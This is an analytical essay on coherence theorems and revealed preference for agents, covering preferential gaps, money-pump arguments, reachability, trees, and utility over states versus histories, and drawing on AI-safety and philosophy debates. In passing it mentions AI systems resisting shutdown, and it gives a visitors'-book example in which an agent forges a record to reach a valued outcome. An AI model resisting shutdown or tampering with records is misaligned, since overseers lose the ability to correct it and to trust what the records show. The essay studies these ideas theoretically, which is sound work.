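In the three rooms, the two readings produce the same policy, so the theorem can't distinguish them. Its definition of revealed preference counts every choice as a comparison, so the agent is classed as indifferent rather than as having a preferential gap. Once a slightly improved option is available, the two agents behave differently, and only the indifferent one counts as coherent under the theorem.

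Even this policy doesn't prove that the agent has a gap. An agent could be indifferent between the egg and the album, and between the album and the egg plus a dollar, and still prefer the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone. Its preferences would be complete but not transitive, and it could make the same four choices. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derive the exact rationality conditions under which such tests reveal incomplete preferences.

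### Does a gap cost the agent anything?

Thornley criticises an argument that advanced AI systems will be expected utility maximisers. Its premises are that agents will follow dominated strategies unless they can be represented as maximising expected utility, and that advanced AI systems will avoid such strategies. He denies that any theorem establishes the first premise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links a set of axioms to expected utility but does not involve dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

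That leaves arguments that an agent with a gap will lose money. Ruth Chang suggested one in 1997. The agent starts with A, can swap it for B, and can then swap B for A−, a slightly worse version of A. It has a gap between B and each of the others. Its preferences permit both swaps, so it may end up with A− when it could have kept A, but they don't require either swap. Thornley's agent has a policy of never settling for an option strictly worse than one it has turned down, so if it swapped A for B, it would then keep B.

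He also shows that this policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent goes on to the second choice only if at least one outcome there is no worse than anything it gives up, so it always has an acceptable option.

One commenter answered by proving that if an agent has a price for moving from any state to any other, and no loop of moves makes it pay a positive total, then its preferences can't be cyclic. Thornley accepted the proof but denied that it supplied what the argument needs, since it rules out only cycles. The proof also assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every pair of states.

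In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth described an agent that keeps whichever pizza it already has, anchovy or mushroom, and saw nothing inherently wrong with it. He later changed his mind, and *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that agents with gaps in their preferences have a reason to fill them.

In their example, two friends share a pizza and accept a trade only if both prefer the new topping.

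| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| David's utility | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| John's utility | 2 | 1 | 3 |

John and David both like pepperoni more than mushroom, but John blocks any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks any trade from anchovy to pepperoni. So they may keep a mushroom pizza when two trades would have brought them pepperoni. They can do better with a contract under which each gives up his veto with some probability. If they choose the probabilities so that they have anchovy as often as before, the only net change is that they have pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Suppose the contract shifts 10% of outcomes from mushroom to anchovy and another 10% from anchovy to pepperoni. David gains 2 points on each outcome in the first shift and loses 1 on each in the second, while John loses 1 and gains 2, so each is 0.1 points better off on average.

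The argument requires what Wentworth and Lorell call strong incompleteness, meaning that the agent prefers one state to another but has no preference between either of them and some third state. Without strong incompleteness, they sort the states into groups with no preferences inside them, rank the groups, and obtain a utility function. For an agent with no preferences among the three rooms, this procedure puts all the rooms in one group and produces the uniform valuation. Its preferences are not strongly incomplete, so their argument gives the agent no reason to change.

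*Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges that the friends in its example are oddly short-sighted, since they plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Thornley made this his main objection in the comments. He agreed that an agent that trades only for something it strictly prefers can miss a gain. For example, it may refuse to swap A for B and so never get the chance to swap B for A+, a better version of A. But he argued that an agent that looks ahead can compare whole sequences of trades, rule out any that ends worse than another available one, and choose freely among the rest. If the agent doesn't know that A+ is on offer, missing it gives the agent no reason to revise its preferences.

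Wentworth replied that an agent can look ahead without knowing which trades it will be offered. Thornley answered that such an agent can treat each choice as a gamble over what may follow. Wentworth also observed that the agents in Thornley's examples never actively prefer to keep their gaps, and Thornley conceded that this remained a problem for his hope of using gaps to build AI systems that don't resist shutdown.

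The agent with the egg and the album shows what each side has right. In each row of the table, it ends with something no worse, by its own preferences, than the alternative, so it follows no dominated strategy from any starting point. But its policy can be improved if the four rows are equally likely and someone chooses the policy in advance. The agent with a gap ends with the egg once, the album twice and the egg plus a dollar once. If it instead took the album in the first row and the egg plus a dollar in the third, it would end with the album twice and the egg plus a dollar twice. The album is as frequent as before, and the egg plus a dollar replaces the egg alone, which the agent likes less. The changed policy also has a strict fit, with the egg plus a dollar first, the album second and the egg last. So the incoherence does make the result worse here, but only for someone who chooses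 for all four rows together, and the theorem has no probabilities over starting points.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) formalises Thornley's side, using a choice rule adapted from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015). Bradley holds that rationality doesn't require complete preferences. Petersen's agent considers the plans it now finds acceptable and picks one that it didn't earlier rank strictly below any of the others. Petersen proves that this agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. If it chose its plan before learning which row of the table it faced, it would reject the policy of the agent with a gap. If it faced a single row and had no earlier choice to make, it could keep either the egg or the album.

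One critic objected that such an agent does fill its gaps, at the outset, when it picks a plan. Petersen answers that picking one plan doesn't make the others unacceptable. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could just as acceptably have gone to the water. A policy in Wentworth and Lorell's sense contains one action for each decision point and doesn't record which other actions the agent would have found acceptable. They reply to critics who prefer a different notion of preference that an agent usually still has revealed preferences, and that coherence arguments apply to those. The mule's revealed preference would be that hay is at least as good as water, but the mule can't make that comparison.

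## Reachability: which outcomes the behaviour compares

A choice reveals a preference only between final states that the agent could have reached from the same decision point, so in the repaired theorem an arrow from X to Y requires a decision point from which the agent can reach both. The environment therefore limits which arrows a policy can have. Wentworth and Lorell's proof starts with an agent that stays put, and it assumes that every state is reachable at every step, so the agent can reach both states in any pair of final states from some decision point. Without that assumption, the same policy can be coherent, and in some environments every policy is coherent.

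### Outcomes out of reach

Suppose we add an attic to the three fully connected rooms. Chutes lead from the attic to each room, nothing leads back up, and the agent can't stay in the attic. The agent may start there but can never end there, so no arrow starts or ends at the attic. A valuation that gives 1 to the attic and 0 to the three rooms therefore fits every policy. There are now 81 policies (three actions at each of four decision points), and all are coherent, including those that stay put in A, B and C.

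The policies became coherent only because we listed the attic among the final states, and the agent's behaviour in the three rooms has not changed. The obvious remedy is to define V only on final states that the agent can reach from some decision point. Then 36 of the 81 policies (44%) fit only the uniform valuation. Under these policies, each of the three rooms is the agent's final state from at least one start. The share is higher than the 22% for the three rooms alone because the agent also chooses among the same rooms when it starts in the attic.

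This remedy doesn't help when every final state is reachable but the final states fall into separate groups. Suppose there are two islands with no boat between them, each with three fully connected rooms. There are 27 × 27 = 729 policies, and all of them fit any valuation that is constant on each island, such as 1 for every room on one and 0 for every room on the other. More generally, if a valuation fits a policy, we can add any amount to all its values on one island and it will still fit. The agent's choices therefore can't show whether it prefers one island to the other.

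We can give the test some content by applying it to each island separately. On each island, 6 of the 27 ways of behaving fit only valuations that give all three rooms the same value. So 36 of the 729 policies, about 5%, fit only valuations that are constant on each island. Each of the other 693 fits at least one valuation that ranks one room above another on the same island.

Groups can also exist when the agent can get from any state to any other. A knight in chess can reach every square, but each move changes the colour of the square it stands on. If the knight has to move every turn, its current square and the number of moves left determine the colour of its final square. From any decision point, it can therefore reach final squares of only one colour, so a valuation that gives 1 to white squares and 0 to black ones fits every policy. If the knight may also pass, it can end on either colour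 with one move left, and the groups merge.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour, face a similar problem. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves a result for deterministic environments that depends on two conditions. An agent that moves at random must be able to get from every state to every other, and the lengths of its round trips must have no common factor greater than one. The islands fail the first condition, and the knight fails the second because all its round trips take an even number of moves.

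### One run from one start

An observer who watches a single run ending in X can assign X the value 1 and every other final state 0. The agent could still reach X at each point on the run, and it did, so this valuation fits everything the observer saw. A single run is therefore never evidence of incoherence, however pointless it looks.

Even Alice, who traded her way down to 5 apples and 1 orange, passes this test. Each of her trades was optimal if she assigns utility 1 to exactly that holding and 0 to every other. Her trades look foolish only if we assume she prefers more fruit.

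AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly argues that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. For a single run in a deterministic environment, a utility function over final states is enough, without one over histories.

In consumer theory, two purchases can be enough to show that an agent is incoherent. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give an example in which two purchases reveal opposite preferences. Prices make one of these preferences strict, so no strictly increasing utility function fits both purchases.

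Terminal valuations are harder to exclude, because a valuation can always give two final states the same value. Each run adds arrows only out of the final state where it ends. The arrows can connect every final state to every other only if at least one run ends in each, so with n final states the observer needs at least n runs. If an agent stays put in a ring of ten rooms with one move left, ten runs, one from each room, are enough to exclude every valuation except the uniform one. After nine of these runs, a valuation that gives 0 to the room where no run has ended and 1 to the others still fits.

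But a world reaches its final time step only once. To learn what the agent would do in other runs, the observer has to reset the environment, test copies of the agent, or work it out from the agent's construction. Any finding of incoherence therefore depends on parts of the policy that a single run doesn't show.

In a discussion of Shah's 2018 argument, a critic remarked that fitting a utility function to whatever a system does works less well once someone specifies the system's full counterfactual behaviour, meaning what it would do in situations it doesn't meet. Shah agreed that expected utility maximisation isn't vacuous in that case, but he doubted that this changed his conclusion. The argument he was attacking starts only from the premise that an AI system is intelligent, and he asked how anyone could get from that premise to the system's counterfactual behaviour. He thought people could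 probably learn a good deal about a particular system's counterfactual behaviour and then ask how coherent the system is.

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* is compatible with this position, since it takes the whole policy as given. The paper attributes the complaint that anything maximises some utility function to ignorance of what coherence means. A footnote exempts Shah, who had told the authors that he knew the claim was misleading on its own and was using it to make a different point.

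However often the observer repeats runs from one starting point, she learns nothing about situations the agent can't reach from there. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for agents that choose partly at random, which reveals more than always acting the same way. When the environment and the probability of each starting point are fixed, behaviour leaves the rewards undetermined in two respects. Rewards can change freely in situations the agent has no chance of meeting. They can also change in ways that add the same expected total to every course of action from a given start, as when a constant is added to all the values on one island.

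### When paths never meet

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in the comments on the August post that the theorem is trivial in another case. Suppose the agent always starts in the same place and its possible paths form a tree, so that they branch but never meet again. Then only one path leads to each final state, so any path the agent takes is the one it would take if it wanted to reach that path's final state. Wentworth replied that this was "technically correct."

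If the environment has only one starting state, any single run has a valuation that fits it, whether or not the environment is a tree. In a tree, we can prove the stronger result that every complete policy has a valuation that strictly fits it, including its actions at decision points it never reaches.

For example, suppose an agent at an entrance can turn left or right, then left or right again, and can't go back. The four final rooms, LL, LR, RL and RR, are named after the turns that lead to them. The agent's policy is to turn left at the entrance and then right. If it were in the right-hand passage, it would turn left. Let each room's value be minus the number of turns on the path to it that depart from this policy.

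| Final room | Departures from the policy | Value |
|---|---|---|
| LR | none | 0 |
| LL | second turn | −1 |
| RL | first turn | −1 |
| RR | both turns | −2 |

From the entrance, the agent ends in LR, the best room. From the left-hand passage, it also ends in LR, which is better than LL. From the right-hand passage, it would end in RL, which is better than RR.

The same method works in any tree. Suppose the path from the start to a decision point P contains k departures from the policy. If the agent follows its policy from P onwards, it adds no departures, so it ends in a final state worth −k. The path to any other final state within reach of P also passes through P, so it contains the same k departures. It must contain at least one more after P, because otherwise it would lead where the policy leads. That final state is therefore worth at most −k − 1. So from any decision point, the policy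 leads to the strictly best final state within reach.

A valuation built this way only measures how closely the agent's path followed its policy. For an agent that always turns left, it ranks the rooms by the number of right turns on the way to each. It is still a valuation of final states, because in a tree only one path leads to each final state.

Two paths to the same final state may contain different numbers of departures, in which case the method gives that state no single value. That alone doesn't produce a contradiction. Suppose that an agent can go to the library or the kitchen from one gate, and to the kitchen or the garden from another. Paths from the two gates meet in the kitchen, but all four policies have a strict fit, because no pair of rooms is available at both gates and the agent never chooses between the library and the garden.

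A contradiction requires paths that form a loop. We can draw a map with a point for every state at every time and a line for every possible step. Suppose the map has no loop, even when we ignore the direction of travel, but some policy has a cycle of arrows. An arrow from X to Y means that a path to Y splits off somewhere from the policy's path to X. We can trace this arrow on the map by walking backwards from X to the split and then forwards to Y. Tracing each arrow of the cycle in order brings us back to X.

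The first step forwards from each split is one the policy doesn't take. On a map without loops, a walk that returns to its start must cross every line equally often in both directions, so our walk must also cross that step's line backwards. But we only walk backwards along steps the policy takes, so the cycle is impossible. By the repaired theorem, the policy therefore has a strict fit.

The reversal in Wentworth and Lorell's proof uses the smallest possible loop, in which each of two decision points can lead to either A or B. The ring of three rooms with one move left has a six-step loop through all three starting points and all three final states.

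### How much a fit excludes

In 1991 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed judging a theory by its Area, the share of all possible outcomes that it allows. A smaller Area makes a test of this kind more demanding, and a theory with an Area of 100% excludes nothing. The same measure applies to policies.

| Environment | Policies | Only the uniform valuation fits | Strict fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fully connected rooms | 27 | 6 (22%) | 3 (11%) |
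| Ring of three, one move left | 8 | 2 (25%) | 6 (75%) |
| Tree with two turns | 8 | 0 | 8 (100%) |

Eight in nine possible policies in the fully connected rooms fail the test for a strict fit, but no policy in the tree can fail it. This is true even though the tree has the largest menu of the three environments, with all four final rooms within reach of the entrance. The tree's menus don't overlap in a way that could expose a conflict. The agent can reach LL and LR from the left-hand passage, RL and RR from the right-hand passage, and rooms on both sides only from the entrance.

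A shopper's purchases can similarly contradict each other only if the budgets overlap. With two budgets, each purchase must be affordable under the other budget. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, calculate the share of possible purchases that pass the standard consistency test, known as the test's Area. In their illustration, about 82% of possible pairs of purchases pass when there are two goods, and about 95% when there are three. They prove that if the number of purchases stays fixed and relative prices keep varying within bounds, this share approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows.

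In their simulations, based on the prices Denver households paid for groceries, this happens quickly. With ten purchases, 95% of possible behaviour passes once there are 11 goods. With fifty purchases, it takes 20 goods. Budgets that lie closer together cross more often, so more inconsistencies are detected. With 25 purchases, 90% of behaviour passes at 14 goods, but if the spread of prices is halved, it takes 42.

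Crawford and Tian also examine a design that sets each new budget so that the shopper can just afford her previous bundle. With 20 purchases and ten goods, 97% of possible behaviour passes under this design, compared with 77% for budgets drawn at random, because the new budget can move so far in or out that it crosses the others less often. A long record of consistent purchases can therefore be weak evidence if the budgets rarely cross, just as a strict fit is no evidence in a tree.

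For any policy to fit only the uniform valuation, every final state must be reachable from some decision point, the final states must not fall into separate groups, and the map must contain a loop. Even together, these conditions are not sufficient. Suppose we add a gate to the ring of three with one move left. From the gate, the agent must go to either room C or a garden, and nothing else leads to the garden. All three conditions hold, but the garden appears in only one choice, so a non-uniform valuation fits whichever option the agent would choose. If it would choose the garden, we can give the garden 1 and the rooms 0, and if it would choose C, we can swap those values.

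When the agent has one move left and two options at each decision point, the final states can be drawn as the nodes of a graph. Each decision point is an edge between the two final states it offers, and a policy gives every edge a direction. Herbert Robbins proved in 1939 that the edges of a connected graph can be directed so that every node is reachable from every other exactly when removing any single edge would leave the graph connected. So some policy fits only the uniform valuation exactly when removing any one decision point would leave all the final states connected. The ring of three meets this condition. The ring with the gate doesn't, because the gate is the only decision point that connects the garden to the other final states.

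## What counts as a state of the world

If the paths through an environment form a tree, every policy has a strict fit. The rooms in the earlier examples don't form a tree, because the agent can reach the same room by several routes. A *history* is the whole sequence of states and actions from the start. Histories form a tree, because two histories that differ at any point can never become the same later. So if we let utility depend on whole histories, every policy has a strict fit.

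### Utility over whole histories

Shah's 2018 argument that any behaviour maximises some utility function relies on this. An agent's policy specifies an action after every possible history. Shah's function gives 1 point each time the agent takes that action and 0 for any other action, so following the policy earns the most points possible.

Over a fixed number of steps, the total equals the number of steps minus the number of departures from the policy. Apart from the added constant, this is the valuation that fitted every policy in the tree. Suppose the agent whose policy is to stay put in the three fully connected rooms starts in A with two moves. If it stays twice, it ends in A with 2 points. If it goes to B and comes back, it also ends in A, but with 0 points, because both moves depart from its policy.

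A co-author of an earlier paper with the same construction suggested adding the condition that an agent earns nothing more once it has departed from its policy. Otherwise, it might depart to earn more later. That can't happen over a fixed number of steps, but it can if the agent's actions affect how long it runs. Suppose an agent's policy is to switch itself off at the first of ten steps, but to keep working if it is still on at the second. Without the condition, it earns 1 point by switching itself off, and 9 by staying on and working through the remaining nine steps.

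One critic replied that Yudkowsky obviously had world states in mind, since his examples of circular preferences stop being circular if outcomes are histories. Shah agreed with both points. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem takes a set of outcomes as given, and these can be world states or histories. Shah objected that choosing world states is a further assumption, which people make by intuition and which doesn't follow from the mathematics.

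### Snapshots and trajectories

*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* offers a definition of coherent behaviour for each choice of outcomes.

Under the first definition, an outcome is the state of the universe at one instant. Each state has a fixed value, and its utility is that value plus the expected value of the best course of action from there. Behaviour is coherent if, under some utility function of this kind, every choice the agent has made was the best one available. This is more permissive than valuing only the final state, because earlier states can have value too.

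Under the second definition, an outcome is the course of the universe from beginning to end, which Ngo calls a world-trajectory. Any set of choices is then coherent, because some utility function gives the highest utility to exactly the trajectories in which the agent makes those choices.

Ngo compares the definitions using an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. Under the second definition, the agent simply prefers trajectories in which it travels in a circle. Under the first, its behaviour is incoherent if it could have stayed in any of the cities, because it would have done at least as well by its own values, and kept the $150, by spending all its time in the city it values most.

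Although Ngo came to doubt these definitions, his cases raise a problem for anyone who defines utility over states.

Some reasonable goals are not about any single state. For example, you might want to write a book that at least one person will read every year for the next thousand years. In any given year, records of whether anyone read it in earlier years may be missing or falsified, so there may be no moment at which the state of the world determines whether you have succeeded. Shah suggested a similar case to Ngo, in which a musician who wants to play a whole song would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that she had played the rest.

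The trip has a different problem because the traveller never returns to exactly the same state. She may be sunburnt or have edited a blog post on the way. Even if not, she is slightly older, she remembers the journey, and the sun has moved. Ngo calls the state she left F and her new state F′. If F′ counts as a different state from F, every choice she makes is between new outcomes, so no series of choices can reveal an inconsistency, even under the first definition.

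When only the state at a fixed time T has value, some of these differences don't matter, because at T the sun is in the same place and the traveller is the same age whichever way she went. Two final states can differ only in things that vary with the route, such as the sunburn, the blog post and her memories.

The book and trip examples make opposite assumptions about how much evidence of the past survives. The book's success is missing from the state because the evidence has disappeared, while F′ differs from F because evidence of the journey remains. If every trace survived, the thousand-year goal would be a goal about the final state, but no two routes would lead to the same state, so every policy would be coherent. If no trace survived, routes would often lead to the same state and the test would exclude many policies, but an agent with the thousand-year goal could fail it. We therefore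 need to say which traces a state includes before defining utility over states can settle much.

### Two doors

A commenter on the August post gave a small example. An agent can enter a building by the front door or the side door, and from either it can go to prize room A or B. Going straight leads from the front door to A and from the side door to B. The agent always goes straight.

If the final state is just the room, the agent's choice of room A at the front door requires V(A) ≥ V(B), and its choice of room B at the side door requires V(B) ≥ V(A). These are the only two final states, so only a uniform valuation fits. If the final state also includes the door, there are four final states. The reader's valuation gives 3 to the two that the agent reaches by going straight and 0 to the others, so it fits strictly, with each choice leading to a higher value than the alternative.

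| From the front door | From the side door | Final state is the room | Final state is the room and the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | strict fit, A above B | strict fit |
| A | B | only the uniform valuation fits | strict fit |
| B | A | only the uniform valuation fits | strict fit |
| B | B | strict fit, B above A | strict fit |

Every entry in the last column is the same because no final state can be reached through both doors any longer. The agent moves the same way under both descriptions, which differ only in whether "in A, having come by the front door" and "in A, having come by the side door" count as one outcome or two.

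### Adding detail to a description

Adding detail to the final states can make an incoherent policy coherent, but cannot make a coherent policy incoherent. To prove this, we describe an environment in full detail and group its final states under labels, such as "in room A". We write g(x) for the label of final state x. A coarse valuation V gives each label a number, so final states with the same label have the same value.

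Suppose V is non-uniform and fits a policy. For every detailed final state x, let

V′(x) = V(g(x)).

Whenever the policy ends in x from a decision point where it could have ended in y, V(g(x)) ≥ V(g(y)), because V fits the policy. By the definition of V′, this means V′(x) ≥ V′(y), so V′ fits the policy too. V gives different numbers to at least two labels, and each label belongs to at least one final state, so V′ isn't uniform either. The converse is false, as the two doors example shows.

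However, a strict fit can disappear when we describe states in more detail. Suppose an agent can go to room A, B or C and always goes to A. Each room has a lamp that the agent could switch on or off but never touches. If only the room counts as part of the state, A is strictly best. If the lamp counts too, the agent ends in A with the lamp on if it started on, and with the lamp off if it started off. The agent could have reached either final state each time, so the two must be equally good, and no strict fit exists. The policy is still coherent, because both states can be better than any state in B or C.

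In the three fully connected rooms with one move left, very little detail is enough to change the results.

| What the final state includes | Only the uniform valuation fits | Strict fit | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
| The room | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| The room and whether the agent moved | 0 | 25 | 2 |
| The room and where the agent started | 0 | 27 | 0 |

Once the final state includes whether the agent moved, there are six final states but only three starting points. To rule out every valuation except the uniform one, a policy would have to end in each of the six from some start, and it can end in three at most. So every policy fits some non-uniform valuation. The two policies that send the agent round all three rooms, in one direction or the other, still have no strict fit. Staying put, the original example of incoherence, now has a strict fit that ranks staying above moving.

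At the opposite extreme, we could give every final state the same label. Every valuation would then be uniform, and no policy would be coherent. The same behaviour can be incoherent under this description and coherent under the one with whole histories, so when we call a policy coherent, we have to say which description we are using.

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* accepts this in principle, holding that coherence concerns "utility over some specific stuff" rather than over anything at all. But it is difficult to justify a particular choice of stuff for a real agent.

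### What the agent can observe

Wentworth responded to Byrnes's tree example by pointing to what the agent observes. In the theorem's environment, the agent observes the whole state at every step. No real agent observes every molecule, so differences between molecules can't be part of a state in this sense. To include them, we would have to add uncertainty about the current state, and the proof would no longer work.

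This excludes microscopic traces but not the agent's memories, which are among the things it observes best. Ngo argues that memories have to be part of the state. A little information gained by exploring can be very valuable, so an agent may sensibly go from a good state to a bad one and back just to learn something. If memories didn't count, that trip would look incoherent.

In the August theorem, the agent has no memory apart from the state. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a fuller treatment would give it a separate memory, so that its choice could depend on all the earlier states. The repaired theorem allows this, because its arrows depend only on where the policy ends and where it could have ended. An agent may remember the door while it chooses a room, but if that memory isn't part of the final state, going straight from both doors still fits only the uniform valuation. To say what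 counts as a state, we therefore have to decide whether the agent's memories can have value, even if we already know what it can observe.

Another commenter suggested that different routes reach the same state only in our maps of the world, never in the world itself. A small change may grow into a measurable difference that nobody could have predicted, so any usable map has to treat some distinct states as the same. Someone objected that different routes can reach the same state in the world, since very different algorithms can compute the same function. The commenter replied that a function is an abstraction, and so part of the map.

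### Reversible physics and the ledger

The laws of physics appear to be reversible, which would mean that the exact state of the world at any time determines its entire past. Byrnes pointed out that a preference never to use one's little finger could then count as a preference about the state of the world on 1 January 2050. That preference would be extremely complicated, since it would concern the exact speeds of vast numbers of air molecules, and acting on it would take complete knowledge of the present and unlimited computing power.

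Byrnes considered this an irrelevant technicality because, as far as anyone can measure, the world can reach the same end by many routes. Suppose an agent cares about what a historical ledger will contain in 2050. It can do whatever it likes for 25 years, then break into the ledger and change the entries. If nobody could alter the ledger, Byrnes would say that the agent doesn't really have a preference about the distant future, and that the ledger is just a way of building an agent that cares about trajectories.

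Ngo also sets reversible physics aside because he thinks our expectations about advanced AI shouldn't depend on such low-level features. He adds that if reversibility did matter, preferences over world states would have all the same problems as preferences over trajectories.

We can test Byrnes's distinction by adding a visitors' book to the building with two doors. The final state is then the room and the door written in the book. If the entry is permanent, each door leads to its own pair of final states, and going straight has a strict fit. If the agent can change the entry when it makes its last move, it can reach all four combinations of room and entry from either door.

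An honest agent that goes straight ends in A with "front" in the book, or in B with "side". It could reach either outcome from either door, so the two must be equally good. The policy is still coherent, because a valuation can give these outcomes 1 and the other two 0. But this valuation would fit just as well if the agent came in by the front door, went to B and forged the entry, so it no longer explains why the agent goes straight. When forgery is possible, an agent that cares only about the record may forge it, while one that cares about the route has no reason to. Byrnes's distinction therefore corresponds to a difference in behaviour, but we can observe it only where the record can be changed.

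### Short and long descriptions

One might instead prefer simple descriptions to contrived ones. A critic of the August post argued that this is less objective than it sounds, because whether something is an optimiser depends on the code used for the descriptions. For any system, one can choose a code that gives the shortest descriptions to the states the system produces in some distant region over the long term. Under that code, the system minimises the length of that region's description.

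Wentworth disagreed that we need to pick out interesting resources first. He thought a notion of space and time was enough, so that we can say which things are far from the system. Another commenter replied that codes can't differ without limit. If L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of the shortest descriptions of x on two general-purpose computers, then

L₁(x) ≤ L₂(x) + c,

where c is the length of a program that makes the first computer imitate the second. The commenter estimated that a rule-based policy, restated as a goal over the history of the universe, would take about 2 to the power of 10⁸⁰ bits to describe. If some computer could describe it briefly, specifying that computer would take about as many bits, and nobody could build it.

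The critic answered that even a modest c leaves a lot of freedom. Suppose c is 1,000 bits in both directions. One goal could take 200 bits on the first computer and 900 on the second, and another goal the reverse. If each extra bit halves a goal's initial probability, the first goal starts out 2⁷⁰⁰ times as probable as the other on the first computer, and the ratio is reversed on the second.

The commenter's estimate also seems far too high. Shah's function is only slightly longer than a program for the policy, because it only adds an instruction to count the steps that match. "Count the steps on which the agent moved" is shorter still. If physics is reversible, even the preference about little fingers can be described briefly in terms of the final state, by a program that runs the laws backwards from 2050 and checks whether the finger moved. That program would take an impossible amount of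 computing, but description length doesn't measure running time. Preferring short descriptions therefore doesn't exclude preferences about the route. A limit on computation might exclude them, but it would need a separate justification.

### Human categories

In ordinary life, people decide which differences between outcomes count without noticing that they are doing so. If you refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, Ngo would call your preferences incoherent, even though you end up with a memory of having refused an ice cream, which you wouldn't have if you had accepted the first offer. We also don't treat outcomes as different just because the leaves rustled at different moments or the static on a television formed a different pattern.

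Ngo thinks the claim that highly optimised agents will appear coherent has content only if we describe outcomes by the features humans consider important and leave out features that extend over time. But then the claim is no longer supported by the usual argument, that incoherent agents lose something by their own standards. An agent can care immensely about television static without violating any coherence condition, and it may then lose nothing by behaving in ways that look circular to us. Ngo concludes that we should stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and instead use Shah's openly subjective notion of goal-directedness.

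One can keep the human description by giving a separate reason why the agent would share it. Wentworth used to argue that people will design and train AI systems to use resources efficiently, and will choose resources that they care about and can measure. He still thought this was right in 2024, though he had come to prefer an argument about distance in space and time. The earlier argument is a prediction about how people will build AI systems, so its strength depends on the evidence for that prediction rather than on the theorem.

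Ngo's objection therefore defeats the claim that we can predict what an agent will do from its coherence alone, but an observer can still use a human description of the world to test an agent. She can check whether the agent's behaviour fits some valuation of the things she cares about, without assuming that the agent classifies outcomes as she does. If the only valuation that fits is one that values them all equally, the agent isn't consistently steering towards any of those things, though this doesn't show that it has made a mistake.

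### Maurice's choices

Philosophers and economists debated how to describe outcomes well before anyone applied the question to AI. Amartya Sen discussed a polite guest in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), and Mamou retells the example in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (2018). A friend offers you a choice of two desserts and keeps the other for herself. You choose a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But between the two apples, you politely take the small one.

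This is the same pattern as staying put in the ring of three rooms with one move left. If the outcome is just what you eat, only the uniform valuation fits the choices. If it also includes what your friend eats, the three choices involve six different outcomes and no longer conflict. A fuller snapshot of the table is enough to distinguish these outcomes without any history, because the rejected dessert is on your friend's plate.

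John Broome's example in *Weighing Goods* (1991) is harder, because the rejected option leaves no such trace. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. He explains that staying at home would look cowardly if he had been offered mountaineering, but not if he had been offered Rome. He therefore treats staying at home as two different outcomes, which makes his ranking of the four outcomes consistent. From best to worst, they are home after turning down Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home after turning down mountaineering.

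If people may always divide outcomes more finely, they can make any choices consistent, and the requirement of transitivity excludes nothing. Broome (1993) used this argument in *Can a Humean be moderate?* against moderate Humeanism, named after David Hume, which holds that any preferences are rational as long as they are consistent with one another. He concluded that a moderate Humean has to become an extreme one, who allows any pattern of preferences, or stop being a Humean.

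He proposed two remedies. One is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other is to count them as different but require indifference between them unless a preference would be rational. For terminal valuations, the two remedies are equivalent. By the earlier proof, giving two final states one label allows exactly the same valuations as keeping them separate and requiring them to have the same value. Both remedies require a prior judgement about which preferences are rational, which a Humean refuses to make.

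Dreier defended the moderate position in 1996. He thought Maurice could be rational if Maurice really cared about how staying at home relates to the option he turned down. Maurice should ask whether he would prefer "home after turning down Rome" to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because if he were offered mountaineering, staying at home would mean turning down mountaineering. We therefore can't learn the answer from his behaviour.

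Mamou objects that the test picks out the wrong people. His character Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but for a different reason. She loves skiing and loves Rome even more, but being in Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. Her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's, yet she may well prefer mountaineering to staying at home in either form, and so fail the test. Alanis is like Mauricette except that she happens to prefer "home after turning down Rome" to mountaineering. She passes, although that preference has nothing to do with her reasons for choosing.

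Mamou answers that decision theory starts only once someone has described the problem, and that the description is implicitly meant to include everything the agent cares about. Maurice's preferences are irrational if he accepts a description with three outcomes but not if he needs four, and he can't maintain that both descriptions are complete. Deciding which one is right requires a separate theory of representation, which Mamou thinks philosophers have yet to develop. He admits that an argument against Humeanism might still succeed within that theory.

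He also considers whether Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory avoids the problem, because it gives the same advice however finely we divide the possibilities. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of staying at home is the probability-weighted average of the ways it could turn out. Suppose staying at home after turning down Rome is worth 10, Rome 7, mountaineering 4, and staying at home after turning down mountaineering 0. If both ways of staying at home are equally likely, staying at home is worth 5, less than Rome and more than mountaineering. Yet Maurice chooses home over Rome and mountaineering over home. He can reply, as Mamou has him do, that plain "staying at home" was never one of his options, because he always knows what he is turning down, so the dispute about the right description remains.

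Moral philosophers have used the same technique to restate whole ethical theories. Under consequentialism, people should bring about the best outcome, which seems to conflict with rules such as never killing one person to stop someone else from killing two. Ngo counts people who follow such rules among those who care more about trajectories than states. But if an outcome includes who did what, we can rank "I killed someone" below "someone else killed two people", so following the rule produces the best outcome.

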